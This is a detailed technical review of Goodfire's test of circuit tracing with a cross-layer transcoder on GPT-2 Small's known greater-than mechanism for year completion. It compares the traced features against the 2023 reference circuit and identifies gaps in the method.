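# Goodfire's test of circuit tracing on a known mechanism in GPT-2

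## The known mechanism: how GPT-2 picks a later year

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal steps by which a neural network turns an input into an output. Some of its methods produce a diagram of those steps for a single prompt. These diagrams are hard to check because nobody has an independent explanation of most of what language models do. It therefore helps to test a method on one of the few behaviours that researchers have already explained in another way.

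Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests circuit tracing on a known mechanism in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder (a sparse network that stands in for part of a model) on GPT-2 Small, then traced how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire's research index dates the post June 11, 2025 and lists it under "Loeffler et al.", but *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) credits it to seven people, with Jack Merullo first and Max Loeffler third.

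The mechanism is only partly known. GPT-2 learned to compare years in ordinary training, without anyone planting a mechanism for it. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) worked out part of the mechanism by experiment in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, and Goodfire describes it as "partially reverse-engineered". So if a traced result disagrees with the 2023 account, either one could be wrong, and how much the disagreement matters depends on how strong the 2023 evidence is on that point.

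### The model and the task

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It splits 1711 into two tokens, "17" and "11". After "to 17", it predicts the next token, and a two-digit number such as "18" is a single token.

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. First come the attention heads, twelve to a layer, which bring in information from earlier positions. Then comes a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write out one layer in a form that simplifies to:

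x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities.

The start year appears several positions before the end of the sentence. An MLP cannot read from earlier positions, so attention heads have to move information about the year to the end. Because every component only adds to the residual stream, the logits are a sum of separate contributions (apart from a rescaling just before the unembedding), so it makes sense to ask how much each component contributed.

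In 2023, Hanna and colleagues wrote sentences from the template "The war lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17", where YY is the last two digits of the start year. They used 120 nouns, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", and centuries from the 1100s to the 1700s. They left out years like 1700, which GPT-2 treats as one token and so would never naturally write as "17" followed by "00". Goodfire's version of the template drops the second "the year".

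Their main measure is the probability difference:

(total probability of two-digit years above YY) − (total probability of two-digit years up to and including YY)

If the model puts 90% on later years, 8% on earlier or equal ones and 2% on other tokens, it scores 82%. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points, and its most likely answer was always a valid year. However, a model that always answered "99" would score almost perfectly without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how sharply probability jumps at YY, by subtracting the probability of the year just before YY from that of the year just after. GPT-2 averaged 6.0%, and its probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after YY, which fits how long wars usually last.

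### Path patching

To find the parts of the model responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a technique that Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, set out in general form. The idea is to feed one route through the network with information from a different sentence and see whether the answer gets worse. Take MLP 10 (the count of layers starts at 0, so GPT-2's last MLP is MLP 11) and a war that began in 1741:

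1. Run the model on the real sentence and record the probability difference.
2. Run it on a substitute sentence that is identical except that the war began in 1701, and save the output of MLP 10 at the last position.
3. Run the real sentence again, but use the saved output in place of MLP 10's own contribution to the logits. Layer 11 also reads from MLP 10, and it goes on receiving the real output.
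4. Compare the new probability difference with the old one.

If MLP 10 normally raises the years after the start year, it will now raise every year after 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 41, and the score will drop. Step 3 distinguishes path patching from cruder swaps. Replacing MLP 10's output everywhere would also disturb layer 11, and the experimenter could not tell which of the two had lowered the score. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer swapping in outputs from a substitute sentence, as here, to setting outputs to zero, because zeros can push a model into states it would never otherwise enter.

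Hanna and colleagues did this for all 144 attention heads and all 12 MLPs, one at a time, and then worked backwards. MLPs 8 to 11 and attention head 1 of layer 9 (written a9.h1) mattered most for the logits. MLP 11 drew mostly on MLPs 8 to 10, and MLP 10 mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 drew on MLP 8 and a9.h1. MLP 8 drew on six attention heads in layers 5 to 8.

### The reference circuit

Path patching locates the components that matter for a behaviour but does not show what they compute, and its results hold only for the sentences in the experiment, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress. To find out what each component computes, Hanna and colleagues multiplied its output by the unembedding matrix. This gives the component's logit attribution, which is how much it directly raises or lowers each token's logit. They plotted the attributions as heatmaps, with start years as rows and predicted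 years as columns.

The heatmaps of the attention heads show a bright diagonal. The heads attend from the last position back to YY, and what they add to the residual stream most strongly favours YY itself. In effect, they copy the start year to the last position. The heatmaps of MLPs 9 and 10 instead fill the triangle above the diagonal, so for each start year these MLPs favour the years after it. MLP 11 does much the same but favours roughly the first fifty years after YY.

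MLP 8 is the only one with a diagonal and no triangle. It works mainly through the later MLPs. When Hanna and colleagues patched its direct path to the logits, performance fell by 14%, and when they patched its paths through later MLPs, it fell by 39%. For MLP 10, the direct path mattered more, with a drop of 56% against 16% for the indirect paths. MLP 9 was nearly even, at 28% direct and 32% indirect.

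They then tested the circuit as a whole. They fed the real sentence only through the circuit's paths and the 1701 sentence through the rest of the model, which is nearly all of it. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the full model's 81.7%. When they swapped the two sentences, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model now gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the model treated every war as starting in 1701, because it would predict an end within the next couple of decades, and most of the real start years are later than that.

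These results strongly support a claim about which parts matter. However, the circuit in the first test starts partway through the model, with attention heads that receive the real sentence in full. An extended version that goes back to the input through MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 scored 71.5%, but the part of the computation that sets what each head looks for still ran on the real sentence.

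### Inside MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues separately patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 of GPT-2 Small and found that most made almost no difference. They drew heatmaps for the neurons that mattered and found that none computed greater-than on its own.

The reason is simple arithmetic. What a neuron contributes to the logit of a predicted year z is

a(YY) × (w · u_z)

where a(YY) is the neuron's activation for that start year, w is its fixed output vector and u_z is the unembedding vector for z. The start year enters only through the activation. Changing YY can make the neuron's pattern stronger or weaker, but it cannot move the point along the row of years at which the pattern switches from lowering to raising. Greater-than needs exactly that point to move.

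Individual neurons do something cruder than greater-than. The fourth most important one always raises the scores of late years. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when YY falls in the last decade or so of the century, where few correct answers remain. The sum of the ten most important neurons is an imperfect version of greater-than, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 is a sharper one. Ten neurons cannot produce it exactly, because each neuron's heatmap has rank one, while a clean step along the diagonal of a table of nearly a hundred years has a rank of nearly a hundred.

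Goodfire's post reproduces the heatmaps of three MLP neurons from the 2023 paper, and Goodfire says these neurons show "clear greater-than behavior". This overstates the earlier finding and sets the wrong standard for any new method. Based on the reference circuit, one would expect a single unit to fail to compute greater-than by itself.

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues re-examined MLP 10 with a per-layer transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network trained to predict one MLP's output from its input. They too found that MLP 10 and a9.h1 were important, but in their account a9.h1 feeds MLP 10, whereas the 2023 patching indicated that it feeds MLP 9. The transcoder's units, called features, fired for start years in certain ranges and boosted the years that followed. With fewer than 24 units switched on, features preserved more of the model's performance than the same number of neurons did.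 Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it boosted all years about equally.

### What the 2023 work left open

Hanna and colleagues say outright that they cannot give a conclusive answer to how the MLPs compute greater-than. They had a promising lead. When they plotted the vectors entering the MLPs in two dimensions, the start years fell into order around a curve, as if GPT-2 had something like a number line. But when they removed those dimensions, performance hardly changed. They also erased from the attention heads' output all information about YY that a linear readout could recover, and the probability difference only went down to 64.7%. (A 17-point drop is not nothing. The score is also a forgiving one here, since a model that had lost track of YY and simply favoured late years would still do well.)

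Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) point to this gap in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* and fill it for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked it for the larger of two numbers and found that number size along single directions causally affects the answer. Some MLP neurons compare the numbers only within limited ranges, and later neurons combine those local results. This doesn't establish that GPT-2 does something similar, since Qwen is much larger and was doing another task, though it would be unsurprising if it did.

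The 2023 experiments also could not rule out a lookup table. The heads might deliver YY, and the MLPs might then raise the probabilities of the years GPT-2 had memorised for it. The same circuit handles price ranges ("from $ 17YY to $ 17") and recovers 88.9% of performance there, which suggests something more general than memorised sentences about wars. But the circuit is also active on "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where GPT-2 confidently and wrongly predicts a later year. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic.

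Other researchers have used the circuit as an answer key all the same. Conmy and colleagues tried it on ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching search. ACDC recovered all five types of component and kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, every one of which the earlier work had found by hand. They nonetheless class agreement with earlier circuits among their "imperfect" metrics. It is also a comparison of parts and wiring only, and a method that claims to explain the computation has more to answer for. On the greater-than task there are four things to check:

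1. Positions and layers. The method should find information about the start year at the YY token, then at the last position, with most of the work on the answer in MLPs 8 to 11.
2. Attention heads. It should identify the heads that move YY to the last position, a9.h1 and the six that feed MLP 8, or at least show that something moves it there.
3. Single units. It should show what each unit does across many start years, and most units should look partial or crude. A transcoder's features need not match GPT-2's neurons one for one.
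4. The sum. Added together, the units' contributions should raise the years after YY and lower the rest, and the dividing line should move as YY changes. This is the fairest comparison between methods, because it does not depend on how each one divides an MLP into units.

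## How Goodfire traced the computation

Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied MLP 10 one neuron at a time. But neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, and because their activations are rarely exactly zero, it is hard to tell when one is really active (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). Circuit tracing therefore replaces neurons with units that a second network learns.

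### From transcoder to cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder imitates an MLP in two steps:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of its output. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec). To compute a feature's activation, the transcoder takes the dot product of x with the encoder vector, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It then multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activation and adds up the results.

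Dunefsky and colleagues trained their GPT-2 transcoders to minimise

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises feature activation. A larger λ leaves fewer features active on each token, which makes the transcoder easier to interpret but less accurate.

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to all layers at once. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature still reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what all the features at or below that layer write to it:

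ŷ_ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k

The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers. Its sparsity penalty uses tanh, which levels off, so a very active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one, and the penalty is closer to a count of active features.

The cross-layer design shortens the explanations. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information that later layers use. Per-layer transcoders use a new feature for each round of amplification. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. Collapsing a path this way risks leaving out steps that the model takes.

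Goodfire's CLT has 49,152 features per layer, 16 for each neuron in a GPT-2 MLP, and 589,824 in all. Because each feature has a decoder vector for every later layer, the CLT has about 3.4 billion weights, nearly thirty times as many as GPT-2 Small. Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and reached an L0 (the average number of features active at once) of 79.

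For simplicity, Goodfire used ReLU, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU, which also sets small positive activations to zero. This probably made little difference. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint report by Goodfire, Anthropic and three other organisations, compared many transcoders trained on GPT-2 and found only a slight advantage for JumpReLU. It also found that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders with about as many parameters, though not dramatically.

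Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give newer reasons for caution about what a transcoder's features represent. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they examined 13 per-layer transcoders for larger models. Many features nearly duplicated a single MLP neuron, and in the later layers these accounted for around half of all feature activity. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, the features that reappeared were mostly the neuron-like ones. Some features in any one CLT could therefore be accidents of its training, and Goodfire used a single CLT throughout.

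Shabalin and Piotrowski also have preliminary evidence against cross-layer connections. In two CLTs, the features that relied most on their later-layer decoders were the least similar to any neuron. I think this is weak evidence, because there is no obvious reason to expect a feature that summarises several layers to match one neuron in one of them.

### Replacement models and error nodes

The full replacement model uses the CLT's estimates in place of all twelve MLP outputs, while the attention heads run as usual. Goodfire reports 59% "token accuracy" for its CLT. It does not define the term in the post, but describes the result as consistent with Ameisen and colleagues, who measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer model reached 50%, on a test that excluded the easiest tokens.

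If Goodfire measured the same thing, its replacement model disagrees with GPT-2 on about 41% of tokens. The CLT must therefore be missing a good deal of computation that affects GPT-2's predictions. The share it misses need not be 41%, because an error in one layer feeds into later layers, and a small error can change the top token when two candidates are nearly tied. The figure is also an average over general text, and Goodfire gives no accuracy for the greater-than sentences, where the CLT could be better or worse.

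To study a particular prompt, Goodfire builds a local replacement model, as Ameisen and colleagues do. This model adds back the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's estimate at every layer and token position. It also freezes the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position) and the normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run.

The local replacement model's output then exactly matches GPT-2's. It would match even if the CLT had random weights, because the added errors make up any difference. The match is therefore not evidence that the CLT is mechanistically faithful, that is, that it computes its output by the same steps as GPT-2.

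Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by disturbing the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). They diverged much further over later layers. Goodfire's post reports no experiments of this kind on GPT-2.

### Building and pruning the attribution graph

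The attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each position, the tokens of the prompt, the most likely output tokens, and the errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error ends there, with the error unexplained.

An edge measures how much one node directly contributes to another. For a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, the contribution through the residual stream is

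a_s × (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t) · (t's encoder vector)

where a_s is the activation of s. If the features are at different positions, attention heads have to carry the decoder vectors across, and the formula gains a matrix for each route. An edge to an output token uses that token's unembedding vector in place of an encoder vector.

These sums are exact because the attention patterns and scaling factors are frozen, which leaves only addition and multiplication by constants between one feature and the next. A feature's incoming edges therefore add up to its activation before the ReLU, apart from any constant term. One backward pass through the model can compute all the edges into a node.

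However, the graph cannot explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the head attended to it.

On the greater-than task, a graph can show information moving from the start year to the last position, but not why the heads attend to that year. It also doesn't identify a9.h1 or the other heads, because heads are part of the edges and have no nodes of their own. An extension by the research group OpenMOSS adds nodes for attention. In *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)*, Neuronpedia announces support for the extension on another model, Qwen3-1.7B.

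Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1.
2. Score each node by its influence on the output, adding up all the paths from it to the output tokens. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and likelier output tokens count for more.
3. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence.
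4. Among the edges that remain, keep those that account for about 98% of the remaining influence.

This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Because step 1 uses absolute values, a feature that lowers the right answer's score can survive as easily as one that raises it. Goodfire wrote its own version of the algorithm and does not give its thresholds. It also left out the step in which Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand.

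The same influence scores measure missing computation more directly than token accuracy does. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Draye and colleagues report a score of about 0.8 for a later GPT-2 CLT. Goodfire doesn't report one in its post, so it is unclear how much of the influence in its 1711 graph comes from error nodes.

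### Choosing features from one prompt

Goodfire built its graph from the 1711 prompt alone. It took the ten output tokens with the highest logits and, for each, the 16 features with the largest direct edges to that token. This gave 160 features before removing duplicates. Goodfire considered only features at the last position, because features at other positions can affect the output only through an attention head.

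This is a reasonable way to get a shortlist, but it has two weaknesses. One is that direct edges ignore a feature's effects through other features. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts, influence along all paths predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges did.

The more serious weakness is that Goodfire used only one start year. A feature that is active only for wars starting in the 1770s has an activation of zero on the 1711 prompt, so it cannot appear on the list, however important it is for those years. The 2023 work instead chose its neurons by their effects across many sentences.

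Goodfire did use other years to interpret the features it had chosen. It ran about 100 prompts, one for each start year, and recorded how active each feature was. It plotted these activations in the same kind of heatmap as in the 2023 work, then hand-picked the features that seemed clearest or most interesting.

### What a single feature can do

Each cell of a heatmap is a logit attribution. For a feature f, a start year YY and a predicted year ZZ, Goodfire computes

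a_f(YY) × (sum of f's decoder vectors) · u_ZZ

where a_f(YY) is the feature's activation and u_ZZ is the unembedding vector for ZZ. The sum runs from the feature's own layer to the last one. It leaves out anything the feature does by activating later features.

This example uses invented numbers and vectors of length two instead of GPT-2's 768. Feature A is in layer 10. Its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for layer 10 and (0.5, 1) for layer 11, which add up to (1.5, 1). If the unembedding vector for "20" is (1, −1), the dot product is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If A has an activation of 2 when the war starts in 1711, its logit attribution for "20" is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

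Suppose feature A's dot products for "05", "20", "50" and "90" are −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1. This list is A's profile. A second invented feature, B, has the profile −1, −2, 1 and 1. B is inactive when the war starts in 1711 and has an activation of 1 when the war starts in 1740.

| Start year | Feature | Activation | "05" | "20" | "50" | "90" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1711 | A | 2 | −2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
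| 1711 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1711 | A + B | | −2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| 1740 | A | 1 | −1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 1740 | B | 1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| 1740 | A + B | | −2 | −1.5 | +2.5 | +2 |

A still wrongly raises "20" for a war that starts in 1740. The limit on single neurons in MLP 10 applies here too, although Goodfire does not say so in its post. A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, but the same activation multiplies all of them, so its profile is as fixed as a neuron's.

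ReLU makes the restriction stricter than it is for GPT-2's own neurons, whose activations can be slightly negative. A ReLU activation is never negative, so the values in a column of the heatmap can fall to zero from one row to another but can't change sign. No single feature can produce greater-than, which requires the column for "20" to be positive when the war starts in 1711 and negative when it starts in 1740.

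Adding the same amount to every logit can change their signs but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The differences between neighbouring years also keep their proportions from row to row. If a feature's profile rises most steeply between 12 and 13, it does so for every start year at which the feature is active.

A sum of features can move the cutoff with the start year, as A and B show. B becomes active for the later start year and pushes "20" below zero. Vertical bands in a heatmap are therefore unavoidable for both neurons and CLT features, so finding them in both isn't evidence that the two methods have found the same mechanism. Comparing sums would be fairer, but Goodfire's shortlist is too narrow for that because it contains only features that were active for 1711.

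## What the tracing recovered and what it missed

Goodfire's attribution graph for the 1711 prompt has a dense band of features running from the token "11" to the last position, where GPT-2 predicts the end year. Most of the activity is in the later layers. This matches the reference circuit, which is unsurprising because no other token in the prompt contains the last two digits of the start year. Any use GPT-2 makes of those digits has to start at that token.

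The features at the last position are more informative. Goodfire shows nine from its shortlist of up to 160, but it picked those nine for being clear or interesting, so they may not be typical.

### The nine features

The table lists the start years that activate each feature and the end years whose logits the feature raises or lowers. Goodfire states the layer only for feature 425104, which is in layer 8. The other layers are inferred from the feature numbers. Each layer has 49,152 features, so if the numbering runs through the layers in order, 425104 falls in layer 8, as stated, and the rest fall in layers 7 to 9.

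| Feature | Layer | Active for start years | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | 8 | nearly all | above 12, especially above 60 | up to 12 |
| 407684 | 8 | nearly all | above about 15 | below about 15 |
| 451291 | 9 | many, but not all | above 39, and around 4 and 12 | around 72 and 80 |
| 461858 | 9 | 6 to 14 | just above 10 to about 30 | above about 30 |
| 349410 | 7 | 11 only | around 11 | not stated |
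| 402486 | 8 | below 27 | below about 27 | larger numbers |
| 399423 | 8 | odd years | even years | odd years |
| 456115 | 9 | not stated | ending in 0 or 5 | ending in 1, 4, 6 or 9 |
| 475549 | 9 | mostly ending in 1 | ending in 2 | not stated |

Feature 425104 contributes more to the logit of "18" than any other feature. The passages that activate it most, called its maximum-activating examples, contain many dates, and its activation peaks just before the later ones. One of those dates is in Roman numerals, so the feature does not depend on digits. But its heatmap barely changes with the start year, and it would raise the logit of "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Feature 407684 behaves similarly, and its examples also include prices, percentages and measurements.

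Both features switch from lowering to raising just above 11 even when the start year changes, so they don't compare end years with the start year, although they appear to when it is 1711. The cutoff is probably a result of how Goodfire searched. Goodfire looked for features that contribute strongly to the most likely answers for 1711, and such a search would find a large-number feature with a cutoff just above 11. A search that started from 1750 would presumably find features with other cutoffs.

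Feature 451291 depends more on the start year, since it contributes nothing for some start years. Goodfire suggests that it may encode several conditional rules. A simpler reading is that its direct effect is an uneven preference for large numbers that is on for some start years and off for others. A feature's profile is fixed, so the bumps around 4, 12, 72 and 80 are in the same places whenever the feature is active.

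The narrow features are more selective. Feature 461858 comes closest of the nine to what GPT-2 should predict after 1711, because it raises the next couple of decades and lowers everything later. But it covers only nine start years, so covering the whole century would take about eleven features of this width. Goodfire suggests that many similar features exist for other start years, but it did not build graphs from other prompts to look for them.

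Goodfire also groups feature 349410 with the greater-than features, although the years around 11 include both right and wrong answers. The feature looks more like the diagonal in the reference circuit, where the attention heads and MLP 8 favour the start year itself. If it is in layer 7, it may help pass the start year to later layers without taking part in the comparison. This is a guess based on the feature's heatmap and number.

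### Is feature 402486 wrong?

Feature 402486 promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, the opposite of what the greater-than task requires. Goodfire describes it as "seemingly incorrect" for the task, yet it ranks 14th of 137 features by influence.

Feature 402486 may be less wrong than it looks, though Goodfire does not make this argument. In the experiments by Hanna and colleagues, GPT-2's probabilities dropped 15 to 20 years after the start year, in line with how long wars usually last. On the 1711 prompt, feature 425104 works against this pattern by raising "90" more than "18". Feature 402486 counteracts this by bringing the late years back down. Together with 407684, which lowers everything below about 15, it favours a range from the mid-teens to the mid-twenties, a sensible prediction for a war that began in 1711. The reference circuit has a looser limit of the same kind in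 MLP 11, which favours roughly the first fifty years after the start.

The argument gets weaker as the start year approaches 27. For 1711, the feature raises 15 valid end years (12 to 26) along with the invalid ones (11 and below). For 1725, the only valid year in its range is 26. So the feature can't be a general limit on how long wars last, though it could be one of several that together make up such a limit. Goodfire doesn't report switching the feature off in GPT-2, which would test the inference. If the inference is right, GPT-2 should then predict later end years for 1711.

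### Features for last digits

The other three features depend on the last digit of the year. The strangest is feature 399423, which is active for odd start years and promotes even end years. It ranks 6th of 146 features for its effect on "20". In the examples that activate it most, it peaks just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as on "and" in "pros and cons" or "or" in "right or wrong". Goodfire concludes that it represents opposition in general, including odd versus even.

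The evidence for this idea is thin. The feature could just be active in two unrelated settings. Its profile is fixed, so it cannot raise odd years when the start year is even. A general preference for the opposite parity would need a second feature for even start years, which Goodfire does not show. In any case, the feature doesn't help with greater-than, since it raises even years on both sides of the start year.

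Feature 475549 is easier to understand. Its examples come from numbered lists, dates and legal documents, where it activates just before a 2. It seems to be a counting feature that predicts 2 after 1. On the greater-than task, this works well for early start years and badly for late ones. Of the ten two-digit numbers ending in 2, nine are valid after 1711 but only one is valid after 1791. Feature 456115 favours multiples of five, and its examples are mostly punctuation marks near a 5, though not consistently.

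Goodfire compares its features to ones that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When that model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the sum, while others use the 6 and the 9 to determine the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. The last digit always matters in addition, but it matters in the greater-than task only when the two years fall in the same decade.

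Lindsey and colleagues also treat attribution graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active on an academic citation, where the model could work out the publication year by adding the journal's volume number to the year before its founding. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the answer indirectly through later features. Goodfire's heatmaps show only direct effects, so a feature like this would look unimportant in them.

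### When heatmaps and examples disagree

Goodfire found that many features' heatmaps did not match their maximum-activating examples. For example, the examples for feature 425104 suggest that earlier dates matter, because the feature is most active just before the latest year in a passage, yet its heatmap is almost the same for every start year. The heatmap for feature 349410 is blank except when the start year is 11, but its examples include many different numbers, most of them followed by a value under 30.

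Goodfire says the reason is unclear and offers two tentative explanations. One is that logit attribution considers each feature in isolation, while features in the full model interact. Interactions could explain why a feature's total effect depends on the start year even though its direct effect does not. They don't explain the conflict over feature 425104, because maximum-activating examples show only when a feature is active, not what effects it has.

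The other explanation is that logit attribution may not carry over to CLT features, which each write several vectors, because researchers developed it for the parts of ordinary transformers. Hanna and colleagues had checked the method for neurons by also measuring the direct effects of the top neurons in MLP 10 with path patching. The heatmaps had the same patterns and differed only in scale. Goodfire reports no similar check for its CLT, so this explanation remains possible.

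The two displays may not conflict much, since they measure different things. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of describing features in four models, including GPT-2 Small. Descriptions based on maximum-activating examples were better at predicting which inputs would activate a feature, but generally worse at predicting its effect on the output. One feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war. It made sense only when they combined the two, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

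On this view, 425104 could be a feature for "a large number comes next". It would be active before the latest date in a chronology without comparing that date to anything. Passages in which a large number follows an even larger one would show whether 425104 compares numbers, because a feature that does should be inactive there. The heatmap for 349410 covers only one sentence pattern, so that feature could be active before small numbers in many kinds of text, even if it is active in the sentence about the war only when the start year is 11.

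### An earlier test with ablation

Dunefsky and colleagues had studied the same task in 2024 with a per-layer transcoder for MLP 10. They also began with a single prompt, then ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and ranked MLP 10's features by how much their activations varied across the prompts.

This ranking favours different features from Goodfire's. A feature like 425104, which is about equally active for every start year, would have a variance near zero. A feature like 349410 would also rank low, because a feature that is active on few prompts has a low variance. A feature with an activation of h on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest has a variance of about 0.01h², while one with the same activation on half of the prompts has a variance of 0.25h², 25 times as large. The two studies may therefore differ partly because they chose features differently.

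Dunefsky and colleagues also had a better way to compare what activates a feature with what it does. For each two-digit number, they calculated how strongly that number's embedding (the vector with which GPT-2 first represents a token) would directly activate the feature. This uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on a choice of example texts. They compared the result with the feature's direct effect on each end year. For the features that varied most, the two matched. The start years that activated a feature most strongly were those where it raised the following end years and lowered the preceding ones.

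Goodfire then tested the features by ablation, keeping the k highest-ranked features, setting the rest to zero and measuring the probability difference. It did the same with neurons. A few transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and the transcoder did better than the neurons until adding the 24th feature made its result worse.

That feature raises all years' logits about equally, but this can't fully explain the drop. Adding the same amount to every year's logit leaves the ratio between the probabilities of later and earlier years unchanged, so it should not make the model favour wrong years. The damage may have come through layer 11, which reads MLP 10's output.

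Whatever the cause, the feature's rank did not show that it was harmful. Only the ablation did. Goodfire reports no ablation or steering (turning a feature up or down to see how the output changes), so it cannot tell whether an odd feature such as 399423 helps GPT-2 with the task, hinders it or makes no difference.

### Scoring the result against the reference circuit

Comparing a traced result with the reference circuit involves four checks: positions and layers, attention heads, single units, and the sum of the units.

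The positions match, but the layers are harder to judge. If the inference from the feature numbers is right, none of the nine features starts in layer 10, although MLP 10 has the largest direct effect in the reference circuit. The two results may be compatible, because a CLT feature that reads in layer 8 also writes to layers 9, 10 and 11 and can therefore stand in for part of MLP 10. But it would skip steps, because in the reference circuit MLP 10 relies on what MLPs 8 and 9 have already computed. Goodfire added up each feature's decoder vectors before plotting them, whereas a separate heatmap for each layer would have shown at which layers the contributions enter.

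Goodfire did not examine the attention heads. It limited the analysis to the last position and acknowledges that this leaves out one of the main strengths of CLTs, the ability to trace interactions between positions. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that a transcoder can help identify a head on this task by tracing their MLP 10 features back through a9.h1 to features in MLP 0 that respond to two-digit numbers. If the inferred layers of Goodfire's features are correct, the features in layers 7 and 8 must get the start year from earlier heads, because a9.h1 acts later. This is consistent with the reference circuit, in which six heads in layers 5 to 8 supply MLP 8.

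The tracing matches the 2023 work best at the level of single units. No feature computes greater-than alone, and most are crude, as the 2023 work suggests they would be. Goodfire says some of its top features depend much less on the start year than the 2023 neurons do, but it compared them with only the three neurons in the paper's main figure. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues show the top ten and note that many contribute about the same whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest, so neurons can switch on and off too. Hanna and colleagues describe no neuron as narrow as feature 349410. That difference is probably real, though it may come from the CLT's sparse training.

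Goodfire compared features with neurons by looking at heatmaps. Comparing their weights, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for larger models, would be more direct. In the layer where they measured activity, features that matched a neuron were typically active about a third as often as the neuron. If the same is true of GPT-2, a feature's heatmap could look like a neuron's with many rows blank, and features and neurons would differ less than the heatmaps suggest.

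Goodfire does not report the most important check, which is to sum its features' heatmaps as Hanna and colleagues did for neurons. It already had the features' activations for about 100 start years, so this would have taken little extra work. The shortlist came from 1711 alone, so the sum would be a fair test only for nearby start years, but it could still have shown whether the cutoff moves between, say, 1708 and 1714. Without the sum, there is no evidence that the traced features compute greater-than together.

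### What Goodfire and others concluded

Goodfire judges the results mostly favourably. It concludes that they "replicate and validate" the ability of CLTs to find interesting structure semi-autonomously, without the labour-intensive interventions of the 2023 study. It also says that the CLT features give a "somewhat less clean" picture than the neurons from the earlier study, and that some features have no clear counterpart among those neurons.

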